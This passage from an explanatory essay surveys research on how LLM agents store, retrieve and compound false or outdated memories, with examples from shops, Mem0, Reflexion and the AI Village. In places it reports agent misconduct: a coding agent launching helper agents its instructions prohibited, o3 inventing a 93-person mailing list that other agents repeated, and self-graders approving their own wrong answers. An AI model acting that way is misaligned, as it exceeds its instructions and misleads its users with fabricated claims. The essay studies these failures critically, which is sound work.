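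But instructions don't help every model. Panthi and colleagues asked their models to preserve tense and aspect, the grammatical difference between "works" and "is working". GPT-5.6 Luna stopped flattening statements altogether, while GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-2-32B got worse. Storing the user's own words in a separate field was more dependable. DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened 99 of 120 statements when it wrote free text, but kept the original wording of all 120 when it filled in a record with a field for it.

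Where a hedge sits in a note also affects whether it survives. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) points out that developers tune memory systems for length, speed and search quality, all of which favour dropping words that don't carry the answer. Kwon gave models 60 claims in two forms, with the source and certainty either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields below it. The models had to compress eight notes into 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. In a repeat on 60 new claims, with the prediction published in advance, labelled fields had nearly the same advantage on Haiku. Padding the bracketed notes didn't help. The labelled form did worst when two sources disagreed, because it had only one slot for a source.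 These word limits are extremely tight, and the difference was small at looser ones.

*Belief Memory* (2026) stores several candidate beliefs instead of a single conclusion, so the alternatives are still available when the agent has to decide. In the jar example, the memory could hold both 100 and 500 until the supplier replied.

All of these methods work only if the agent wrote down its doubt. In the original version of the shop's story, the agent never wrote "probably", so even an extraction prompt that preserves every hedge would store the figure as a plain fact. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens whenever one component hands a decision to another, because a near-tie between several options can produce exactly the same output as a confident choice. If the model found 100 and 500 almost equally likely and wrote 500, its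 note would be identical to one copied from a price list. The paper proposes passing along information from the model's internal state to carry the doubt that the text leaves out.

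## Why an agent believes what it reads in its own memory

The invented minimum of 500 is in the shop agent's notes as a plain statement. The agent could still avoid the mistake if its search left the entry out or the model doubted it. But the usual search methods don't check whether an entry is true, and a model has little reason to doubt a plain statement in its own records.

### How a false entry ranks

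In Zhang and Li's example of Alice's graduation year, the false 2015 is as relevant, as novel and as recent as the true 2012. They make this point about programs that decide what to save, but it applies equally to retrieval, which uses much the same criteria. Set out for retrieval, the argument has three premises:

1. The program picks entries by their relevance to the question, their age or their expected usefulness.
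2. A false entry can score as well on all of these as a true entry about the same thing.
3. The model that answers treats the entries it receives as evidence.

If all three hold, a false entry will influence answers about as often as a true one. A better search engine won't help because, as Zhang and Li point out, even a perfect search would return the false entry.

The premise about how programs pick entries describes most current systems. A typical scoring rule appears in *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a benchmark for outdated memory entries:

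$$\mathrm{score}(m) = \mathrm{sim}(q, m) + \lambda\, d^{\,\mathrm{age}(m)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the question $q$ and the entry $m$. The number $d$ is below 1, so the second term shrinks as the entry ages, and $\lambda$ sets how much recency counts. The formula doesn't depend on whether $m$ is true. The question "When did Alice graduate?" names Alice but no year, so an entry with 2015 is about as similar to it as an entry with 2012.

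Murshed tested how well similarity search picks the current version of a fact over outdated ones. The benchmark has 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The program stored every version and then searched for the current one. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Most of the facts had only two versions, so this is close to chance.

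Age is more informative, at least for facts that change, because the newer version is normally the right one. When the program took the two most similar entries and put the newer one first, the current version came first for 92.5% of questions. But an entry's age doesn't show whether it was invented. If the correct year, 2012, entered the store in March and a garbled one, 2015, entered in May, the same rule would put 2015 first.

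Whether a usefulness score is evidence that an entry is true depends on how the program measures usefulness. A prediction that the agent will need the entry again isn't evidence, since the shop needs to know the minimum order whether or not the stored figure is right. But if the program records how tasks turn out, and every order that relied on an entry failed, it would have some evidence against that entry. So the argument is sound for relevance, and for age when the error is an invention, but it doesn't cover systems that track results.

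### When a contradiction exposes the error

A false entry might also contradict a true one in the agent's memory, but this helps only if a program gives the model both entries together and the model picks the right one.

The agent's memory contains no correct minimum order for the jars that would contradict the invented one. This is probably common with invented facts, because agents guess mostly where they lack information. An email offering a trial box of 100 jars would indirectly cast doubt on a minimum of 500, but a search for "minimum order" might not return the email.

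The case of Alice's graduation is easier if the store also contains 2012. Both entries match the question, so the search will tend to return them together. When Murshed's program kept every version of a fact and searched by similarity, the top five results included both a current and an outdated version for 97% of questions.

Some programs try to resolve the clash earlier, when they save a new entry. They first have to recognize that the two entries concern the same fact. A common method assumes they do if their embeddings are similar enough, and overwrites the older entry. In Murshed's tests, this method returned the current version for 86% of questions when every entry used the full name. When later entries used a shortened name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 51%. Part of that drop came from the search, which also worked less well with short names.

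A model that receives both the current and outdated versions of a fact doesn't necessarily notice the conflict and become cautious. Murshed compared two memory policies that returned the same top result for all 468 questions. One policy removed the outdated versions, and the other left them further down the list. When entries had no dates, leaving the outdated versions in lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points with one answering model and 65.6 with another. Some loss is unavoidable in this case because the model can't tell which version is current without dates.

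In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a model four statements for each of 74 questions. They numbered the statements in order of time and told the model that a higher number replaces a lower one. In one condition, the four were the latest statement of the fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. In a typical pair, the outdated statement was that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and the latest was that Thomas Kyd did, so Kyd was the correct answer for the test.

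That single swap cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a model went from right to wrong, it gave the outdated value. In a separate test on 100 questions, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text always included the latest statement.

Psychologists call a similar pattern in people proactive interference. Someone who learns to pair A with B, and later A with C, may still answer B when prompted with A. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts this kind of experiment to agents.

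The two Qwen models are small, and the larger one did much better, so the strongest current models would presumably lose less. But larger models have the problem too. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the evidence it needed and still failed 36 of 306 questions. Model judges from two families agreed that 16 of these failures were "state drift", where the model uses a wrong value instead of the current one. Human annotators tended to see less drift than the model judges.

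### When outdated entries make memory a handicap

A wrong entry can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with streams of tasks in which the right tool changed partway through without notice. An append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, worked well until the change. Afterwards, the agent succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with this memory, compared with 30.9% with none. The results were similar when the tasks involved real files (20.3% against 29.8%), but the gap was far wider in a test where user preferences changed (13.8% against 83.7%).

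A fixed program carried out these tasks, not a language model. The figures therefore describe an agent that follows its memory by design, and leave open how often a language model would do so. Zhou and colleagues also give a simple condition for when memory does more harm than good. Suppose the search returns an outdated entry with probability $\xi$, and the agent follows it with probability $\eta$. Let $b$ be the gain in success rate from entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if

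$$\xi\eta > b$$

For example, if a search returned a wrong entry in 40% of tasks and the agent followed it in half of those, the remaining entries would have to add more than 20 percentage points to make the memory worth having. The condition also applies to invented facts, because it doesn't depend on whether the wrong entry was ever true.

### A conclusion without its source

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests what an agent can do with a wrong entry once someone tells it that something is wrong. A model is given a shopping problem with 7 notebooks at \$4 and 9 pens at \$2, which come to \$46. The opening message also contains a false claim that the pens cost \$27 in total, so the model gets a total of \$55. Several more turns build on that figure. A new session then starts with only a short note from the old one. The user says that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks the model to recheck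 it, without giving the right number.

The reclaim rate is the share of cases in which the model then reaches the correct answer:

$$RR(\pi, g) = \Pr[M(m_\pi^g, \delta) = y^* \mid \text{drift}]$$

$M$ is the model, $\delta$ is the correction and $y^*$ is the right answer. The note $m_\pi^g$ depends on the policy $\pi$ for what to keep and on $g$, which sets how much of the original material survives. "Drift" means the model had already committed to a wrong answer.

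Kwon compared three kinds of note. One kept the conclusion ("the total is \$55") without the prices and quantities, and another kept only the prices and quantities. The third, a control, kept only the conclusion but added neutral filler until it was at least as long as the note with the prices and quantities. At the heaviest compression, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right total in 99% of cases from the prices and quantities, but never from the conclusion, with or without filler. For Grok 4.3, the rates were 100% from the prices and quantities and 0% from either note with the conclusion. Since filler didn't help, the length of the note doesn't explain the difference.

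As expected, the models could not work out the correct total without the prices. Both declined to answer every time when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Grok's wrong answer was always the old total. Both models had just been told that one of the components was wrong. Without that warning, which nobody gives the shop's agent, they would probably have repeated the total more often.

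A memory that contains only a wrong conclusion can therefore be worse than an empty one. When the memory is empty, the model can see that it lacks the information, and can say so or look for it. When the memory holds a wrong conclusion, nothing appears to be missing, and the note includes nothing the model could use to check it. If the shop's notes had contained no minimum order, the agent would have had to ask the supplier.

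In ordinary text, four of the eight models Kwon tested gave more wrong answers with the bad note than with an empty one. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases. But when the reply had to go in a required number field, as it often does in a tool call, those four could not decline, and they entered the wrong total from the note in 72% to 100% of cases. With an empty note they never entered that number, though they often made up another one. An agent faces the same constraint when it uses an ordering tool with a required quantity field.

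Kwon found something similar on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where the model had to exchange an item using a faulty memory. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always handed the case to a human when they had that option. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange 79% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 4% of the time. The test used 12 cases, and it doesn't confirm that a faulty memory is worse than an empty one, because some weaker models also made wrong exchanges with an empty memory.

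Keeping the source works less reliably when the notes aren't built by hand. When Llama was prompted to pick out the source from a transcript and write the notes, the reclaim rate ranged from 49% to 88%. It reached 100% on the arithmetic problems when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and read the notes. With Mem0, the rate on arithmetic was only 9% to 12%. Its entries contained an average of 38 numbers that hadn't occurred in the session. Some were correct recalculations, but the storage step invented others, including a false pen count that made the wrong subtotal add up.

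A wrong conclusion can also do harm when the source is in the same note. Llama recovered the correct total in 99% of cases from a note with just the prices and quantities, but in 61% from a fuller note that contained the prices, the false subtotal and the wrong total. Grok recovered it every time from either note.

### From outdated facts to invented ones

Much of this evidence concerns facts that were once true, or that a test treats as once true. Whether it also applies to hallucinated facts depends on what is in the model's context when it answers.

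In the Qwen experiment, the models may have chosen the outdated value because it was familiar, not because it was in memory. The outdated statements often matched what the models had learned in training, as with Beaumarchais, while the newer ones contradicted it. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a supply-chain assistant 24 facts about entities with nonsense names. Six of these facts were false from the start. The assistant drew conclusions from the facts and saved those too. Twenty steps after each false fact arrived, the program replaced it with the true one. The assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when a conclusion drawn from the false fact stayed in memory, 99.6% when the conclusion was removed, and 99.1% when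 it was replaced with an unrelated statement of the same form and length.

So a leftover falsehood misleads a model even when training can't have made it familiar and the corrected fact is available. The loss of about nine percentage points is much smaller than the 55-point loss for Qwen2.5-7B, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from familiarity, because the models and tasks also differ. An invented detail might be more like Beaumarchais than like a nonsense name, because the model generated it as a likely detail and the same model may rate it as likely again when it reads the note.

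A more important difference is that in these experiments on outdated facts, the correct value was nearly always available, so the model could choose it. The shop's agent has only the invented 500. The results therefore probably understate how often an agent will follow an invented fact when no other value is available.

Kwon's wrong totals are closer to the jars example because they were never true, though the error came from a planted note. Kwon also tested the models' own errors and found a milder form of the same effect, with Llama mostly declining to answer. Unlike the shopping problem, which had prices to save, the guess of 500 had no source, so a policy of saving sources instead of conclusions would correctly have left the shop's note without a figure.

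### Agents copy their own past mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the errors in the agents' memories came from their own work. The agents stored complete past cases, each consisting of a task and the agent's response, and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for a new task. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned short driving routes, and the third classified network attacks. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models.

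Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the new response resembled the old response. They call this experience-following. It is helpful when the old response was right, but an agent that retrieves a bad response will tend to repeat it. The results depended heavily on which cases the agents kept:

| Cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
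|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse after saving everything than with their small starting set, even though they had over 2,000 cases to draw on by the end. The effect on the network agent was negligible.

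A large memory differs from a small one in more than its errors, so Xiong and colleagues also tested the effect of the errors alone. They reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored routes with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the agent saved every case, it fell further behind this error-free version as the run went on. This is good evidence that agents repeat their own mistakes when they find them in memory. However, copying a worked example isn't quite the same as accepting a stated fact, because an agent might copy a bad route without any belief about whether it was correct.

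The same experiments show that a record of results can help. Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the judge. Usefulness can therefore stand in for truth when it is measured reliably, but an agent at work rarely has the known answers.

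### How people judge where a memory came from

People also mistake their own thoughts for things they have learned. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard framework for how people work out where a memory came from. An encyclopedia entry of the same title gives the example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it.

*Monitoring what is real*, a psychology paper on memory errors, describes a framework in which human memories carry no label naming their source, so people infer it from features of the memory. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for judging whether a memory came from outside or from one's own mind.

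People also use plausibility to judge where a memory came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such inferences work well only when events match expectations.

The comparison with agents is only partly accurate. An agent reading an entry without a source label also has to infer where it came from, and 500 is a plausible figure for a supplier's price list. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that can't tell its own words from a user's will treat its own mistakes as facts from the user. But a person has more to go on than an agent reading its notes. The line "Minimum order for jars: 500 units" has no sensory detail and no trace of the thinking behind it, although the session in which the agent guessed the number contained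 some of these clues.

Unlike human memory, an agent's memory can include an exact record of where each entry came from, along with the original conversation to compare it with. If the program doesn't save these, neither the agent nor its users can judge the source. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents picked up false claims while browsing a simulated social network in the background, and these claims influenced their behaviour in later sessions in up to 76% of cases. The paper contrasts this with a search that the user requests, where the agent is likely to give a reference that the user can inspect. A claim from memory comes without a reference and looks like the agent's own knowledge.

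## How later reasoning makes a false memory look confirmed

An agent that relies on a false entry usually writes more text based on it. When the shop's agent orders 500 jars to cover a shortage of 120, it logs the order, adds "buy jars in lots of 500" to the restocking plan, and asks a bookkeeping agent to budget for the surplus. A month later, the figure is in four places in the shop's records. All four come from one guess, but the later three look like separate confirmations of the original note.

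### Counting an echo as new evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, shows how large this mistake can be:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim that the minimum order is 500, and $E$ is a new piece of evidence. The last fraction, the weight of the evidence, is how many times more likely $E$ is if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false.

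Suppose the agent's guess of 500 has a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7. Confirmation from an independent source, such as a trade directory, might multiply those odds by 4. If the agent treats the order log as equally strong evidence, the odds become 12 to 7, and its belief that 500 is right rises to 0.63. Treating the restocking plan the same way raises the belief to 0.87, and adding the budget raises it to 0.96.

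But the agent copied the figure into the log and the plan from its own note, and the bookkeeping agent got it from that note too. All three entries would contain 500 whatever the supplier's real minimum was, so each has a weight of 1 and the belief should still be 0.30. The 0.96 is the confidence that the entries would justify if they were independent. It doesn't measure any agent's confidence, because a language model doesn't normally work out odds as it reads its notes.

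A successful action can mislead the agent in the same way. When the supplier accepts the order for 500 jars, the agent may take this as proof that it had the minimum right. But a supplier with a minimum of 100 would accept the same order, so the sale rules out only minimums above 500. An order for 120 jars would have tested the belief, but the agent never placed one because it believed the minimum was higher.

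A second model's agreement should be better evidence for a memory than another copy of it, though perhaps not much better if the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without access to the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4 mini approved 54%.

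Three models from the GPT-5.4 family then regraded Haiku's answers. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The errors of the two larger models had a correlation of 0.69, so adding the second as a grader helped little. The verdicts of a checker that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for the best of the three GPT models.

A false memory can look confirmed when later content repeats it or relies on it. The memory system can extract it again from the agent's own output, the agent can build conclusions on it, and other agents can copy it.

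### Extracting the same entry again

When a search puts a stored entry into the context window, the agent often repeats the entry in its reply. The reply then goes to the model that extracts facts for storage. That model's input may not show that the statement came from the memory store, so the model returns it as a new fact.

The best-known example comes from a personal agent that ran for 32 days in February and March 2026 on a modified version of Mem0. Its developer, jamebobob (2026), reports in *mem0-vigil-recall* auditing all 10,134 entries in the store and classing 97.8% of them as junk. The full audit is issue 4573 in the mem0 repository. According to *Jamgate*, the documentation of another memory tool, 808 entries recorded that the user preferred Vim, a text editor that nobody in the system used. The extracting model had hallucinated the preference once. Later sessions retrieved the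 entry, and the system repeatedly extracted it from its own output.

That is 8% of the whole store, or about 25 copies a day. So many copies can also fill the search results. If a search returns the five closest entries, as in the version of Mem0 described earlier, a question about text editors could bring back five statements about Vim. In the jar example, an agent that treated four such copies as independent evidence would raise its belief from 0.30 to 0.99.

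Mem0's managing stage should have discarded the duplicates, but in this installation it evidently failed hundreds of times. Even a perfect duplicate filter would have left one false entry about Vim.

The audit covers one user and one installation, which included the developer's own changes to the software. For the first 20 days, the extracting model was gemma2:2b, a very small model with about two billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over for the last 12 days, and *Jamgate* reports that 89.6% of its batch was junk. Neither percentage is a contamination rate, since an entry can be junk because it is trivial rather than false. It is also unclear how many of the 808 copies date from the first 20 days, so the case doesn't show that a stronger model would have started this loop or kept it going. A Mem0 maintainer has since described changes made in April 2026 to address these problems.

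*Jamgate* argues that without a check between extraction and storage, a stored hallucination "will be re-extracted forever", however good the model. This is overstated, and Jamgate's developer has an interest in the conclusion because the tool is such a check. The loop continues only while searches keep returning the entry and the extracting model keeps mistaking it for new information. A better model might recognize repeated statements more often, but it would still have trouble with a false preference that it had no reason to doubt.

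Systems that keep a single running summary have a related problem. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for wrong claims that survive because the model writes each new version of the memory from the last one. If the program dates the summary by its latest rewrite, an old guess can look current, even though rewriting doesn't add copies of it. *KEEPER* measures how many errors survive and how many correct facts do. Both numbers are necessary because a system could remove every error by deleting everything.

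### Building conclusions on the entry

A duplicate filter might catch 808 nearly identical sentences, but it is much less likely to catch conclusions, which needn't resemble the entry they came from. The shop's agent might conclude from the minimum order of 500 that this supplier is unsuitable for small orders, that the storeroom needs another shelf, and that glass jars tie up too much money. None of these conclusions mentions a minimum order, and all three stay in the notes if the shopkeeper later corrects the figure. In Chae and colleagues' supply-chain test, described earlier, such leftover conclusions caused errors even when the corrected fact was available.

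An agent can also base a goal on a false memory. An early example is Gemini Plays Pokémon, an agent built with Gemini models and cited in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It kept a summary of the game and a list of goals. When false statements about the game got into them, the agent could spend a long time pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a similar failure in a coding agent that had to audit 64 files in 16 phases. The run was so long that the program replaced the conversation with a summary 138 times. The program reinserted ten facts after every summary, and these stayed intact. But only the conversation recorded which files belonged to which phase, and the agent eventually lost track of this. It skipped two phases and made up a new numbering that reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206", then audited finished files again to fit the new numbering.

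The agent may have kept to the invented numbering because it was arithmetically consistent. Each new phase followed from the one before, so comparing them would have revealed no error. Only a fact from outside the scheme, such as the total of 64 files, could have shown the error. The agent did look for outside confirmation, but in a task specification that had never existed. It searched old transcripts 37 times, queried its memory nine times, and launched three helper agents, although its instructions prohibited launching them.

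That was a single run. Asadolahi and colleagues tried to measure how much a loop of this kind adds over many tasks. Their agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions, graded each of its own answers, and stored it with the grade. For each new question, it received the four most similar past cases. They describe the loop with two equations:

$$e = e_0 + \kappa p, \qquad p' = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

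Here $p$ is the share of trusted entries that are wrong. The agent's error rate, $e$, starts at $e_0$ and rises with $p$ at a rate $\kappa$. The agent approves a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and a share $s$ of its right ones. The result, $p'$, is the share of wrong answers among newly trusted entries. The share of wrong entries in the trusted memory stops changing when $p'$ equals $p$.

With the values Asadolahi and colleagues measured ($e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$, $s = 0.90$), the formula predicts that 45% of trusted entries will be wrong, and the observed share was 42%. Without the loop ($\kappa = 0$), it predicts 28%. They conclude that errors in memory compound.

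The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the 28% depends on an estimate that an agent with no trusted errors in its memory would get 32% of questions wrong. An otherwise identical agent with no memory got about 48% wrong, and with that error rate the same formula gives 43%, almost exactly the observed share. The loop may have made this memory much worse than an error-free one, but the agent with memory was still slightly more accurate than the one without, at 54.0% against 52.4%.

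A direct intervention provides better evidence. In another version of the agent, the program removed the "correct" grade from entries with warning signs, such as a query that crashed or returned nothing, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, to 56.9% averaged over two runs, so unearned trust in some of the old answers had been lowering the agent's accuracy.

### Lessons from failed attempts

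An agent that writes lessons from its failures can confirm its own mistakes in another way. If it misdiagnoses a failure, follows the wrong diagnosis and fails again, it then has to explain the new failure with the old explanation in its context. Dixit and colleagues looked for cases where the lessons stopped changing in agents built on *Reflexion* (2023), which is the pattern behind what they call memory confabulation.

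They used public logs of old Reflexion runs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 134 household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, over up to 15 trials. To measure repetition, Dixit and colleagues compared the wording of the lessons for each task:

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\text{lessons after the first that nearly repeat an earlier one}}{\text{all lessons after the first}}$$

Two lessons count as near-repeats if a standard text comparison scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher. The reflection repetition rate (RRR) is 0 if every lesson is new and 1 if all are near-repeats. Dixit and colleagues call a task frozen if its rate is 0.5 or more, which was true of 16 of the 50 tasks that produced any lessons. Frozen tasks took 7.6 trials to solve on average, compared with 1.5 for the others.

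Dixit and colleagues then checked whether the lessons for the frozen tasks named the right object, using each task's file name as the reference. None of the 121 lessons did. To find out whether the lessons had caused the failures, they reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before every trial. On the first trial, the agent solved two tasks that had taken seven and eight trials in the old logs. It failed the other 14 in all ten trials. They conclude that memory caused the earlier failures on the two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond the model's ability.

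The old logs don't fit this conclusion. A table in the paper lists how many trials each of the 16 tasks originally took to solve, from 2 to 14. These add up to 121, the same as the number of lessons, as one would expect if the agent wrote a lesson after each failure and stopped when it succeeded. Ten of the 14 tasks that were supposedly beyond the model's ability took fewer than ten trials. Yet the same table lists zero tasks as solved in the original runs.

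The results appear to show that the agent solved ten tasks while reading lessons about the wrong object, and then couldn't solve them without those lessons. A simpler explanation is that the analysis paired lessons about the right tasks with the wrong task names. The tasks have numbers, such as env_22. If the numbering in the old logs differed from the numbering behind the file names, a sensible lesson about heating a tomato would end up next to a task about cooling a mug. The pairings could still be correct, since the agent received the correct task on every trial and may eventually have ignored its memory. The model or the simulation may also have changed between the old runs and the new ones.

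A mismatch would also explain why the score was exactly zero out of 121, while in newer runs the lessons named the right object at least 86% of the time. Comparing the task description inside each log with the name that Dixit and colleagues assigned to it could settle the question. The code behind the original runs, published by noahshinn, also has a switch for turning the memory off, so it should be possible to compare runs with and without memory under otherwise identical conditions.

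Until someone does this, the 0 of 121 is weak evidence that the agent forgot its task. The memory-wipe result (seven trials with memory, one without) is uncertain for the same reason, since it means little if the two runs were of different tasks. The repetition rate compares lessons only with one another, so it doesn't have this problem, but it has a milder one. An agent that fails more often has more chances to repeat itself, which may account for some of the strong correlation (0.81) between repetition and the number of trials.

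Programming tasks offer cleaner examples. On each of four HumanEval problems, the agent repeatedly wrote nearly the same diagnosis. One problem was a search for the zero of a function. In all nine lessons for it, the agent wrote that the code "does not update lower_bound and upper_bound", but it never identified the input that made the program loop forever.

Dixit and colleagues use a short program, rather than the agent, to identify what went wrong. The program reads the log and picks out actions that got the response "Nothing happens" or that the agent kept repeating. It adds these to the prompt along with the task description, and the agent writes its lesson about those failures. In the household tasks, the repetition rate dropped from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. With the equivalent change for programming, where the prompt names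 the failed test, the agent solved one more of the four problems but failed one that it had solved before. Factual feedback made the lessons less repetitive, but it improved task results only slightly.

These models are very old by the standards of late 2026. The somewhat newer GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its lessons. It repeated itself nearly as much, with a rate of 0.53, and solved only two of the tasks.

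Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied newer models and a subtler route, which they call error reproduction. A wrong lesson affects what the agent does, and a model then uses the log of those actions to write the next lesson, so the error can come back even after someone deletes the original lesson. In the shop, if someone deleted the note about the minimum order, the log would still show that the agent bought 500 jars, and a model looking for patterns in the log could easily write "jars: order 500".

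Their most direct test compared agents that wrote a lesson for the current task and then discarded it with agents that kept every lesson for later. Discarding was better in all four comparisons:

| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved, lessons kept | Tasks solved, lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
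| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

The gap is very large for Llama on the household tasks and much smaller for the stronger Qwen model. It doesn't prove that the kept lessons were false, because a lesson written for the current task fits it better than one written for an earlier task, and an old lesson takes up space in the context window even when it is true.

Wang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that errors reproduce. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the lesson. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because an agent often fails at them and keeps retrieving the same family of lessons. Wang and colleagues present the link as only descriptive. Nobody has yet traced a particular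 false statement from one lesson, through the agent's actions, into a new lesson in a way that rules out coincidence.

### Copying between agents

When several agents work together, each can mistake the others' memories for independent reports. The clearest case comes from the AI Village, a project where AI agents pursue a shared goal for about two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In spring 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* is the project's own account of what happened.

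OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. They kept searching even though several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

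Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues it had contacted. After four days, the agents accepted that the original list had never existed. The event took place anyway, and 23 people attended it in a San Francisco park.

The file shows how agents can create evidence for something one of them made up. Before Sonnet created it, the only evidence for the list was what o3 had written. Afterwards, any agent that searched the shared files could find a document with the right name and the right number in it. An empty export looks more like lost data than data that never existed. If the agents had kept one of the rebuilt lists, a later search would also have found addresses in it.

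Nobody tested why the corrections failed, but the arithmetic of the jars suggests one reason. Suppose a correction is 20 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. An agent that correctly kept its belief at 0.30 drops to 0.02 after the correction. An agent that counted three echoes as evidence and reached 0.96 drops only to 0.58, so it still thinks the claim is probably true. Four agents that each remember the list, plus a file with its name, could have the same effect as the echoes.

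Each failed search was also only weak evidence that the list did not exist. If each search has a one-in-five chance of finding a list that exists, an agent that starts out 90% sure should still be 88% sure after one failure. After ten independent failures it should be about 49% sure, but only if it remembers all ten. An agent whose memory includes "recover the 93-person contact list" as an open task, but does not include a count of the failed searches, could start each day nearly as confident as the day before.

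People corrected the agents in a chat, but the claim was stored in the agents' memories. A chat message affects later sessions only if an agent saves it or deletes the memory entry that the message contradicts. Each of the four agents had its own memory, so an agent that dropped the claim could pick it up again from any of the others. The organizers observe that the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them to memory.

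The agents also had some reason to be wary of the chat. Some visitors had helped them with phone calls and forms, but others had tried to distract them by asking for emails about budgies or suggesting they look at pictures of cats. The agents lacked a way to compare the visitors' statement with the origin of their own belief, a single message from o3.

One organizer tried to tell the agents where a closely related false memory came from. The agents believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, quotes the organizer's message, which told them categorically that this was wrong, that one of them had probably hallucinated it and that "you all recorded it to your memory". This correction is better than "the file does not exist" because it explains why four memories agree, which gives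 the agents a reason to stop counting them as four separate pieces of evidence. It would last only if it also led each agent to remove the claim from its own memory.

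## How common hallucinated memories are

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents in ordinary use save details they made up and later rely on them. The published figures come mostly from benchmarks and range from under 1% to 95%, partly because they measure different things. "How common" can refer to any of four rates:

- **Per write:** the share of new entries that are false when a model saves them.
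- **Per store:** the share of all entries in a memory store that are false at a given time, which is the contamination rate.
- **Per retrieval:** the share of searches that return at least one false entry.
- **Per action:** the share of actions in which the agent relies on a false entry.

### From one rate to another

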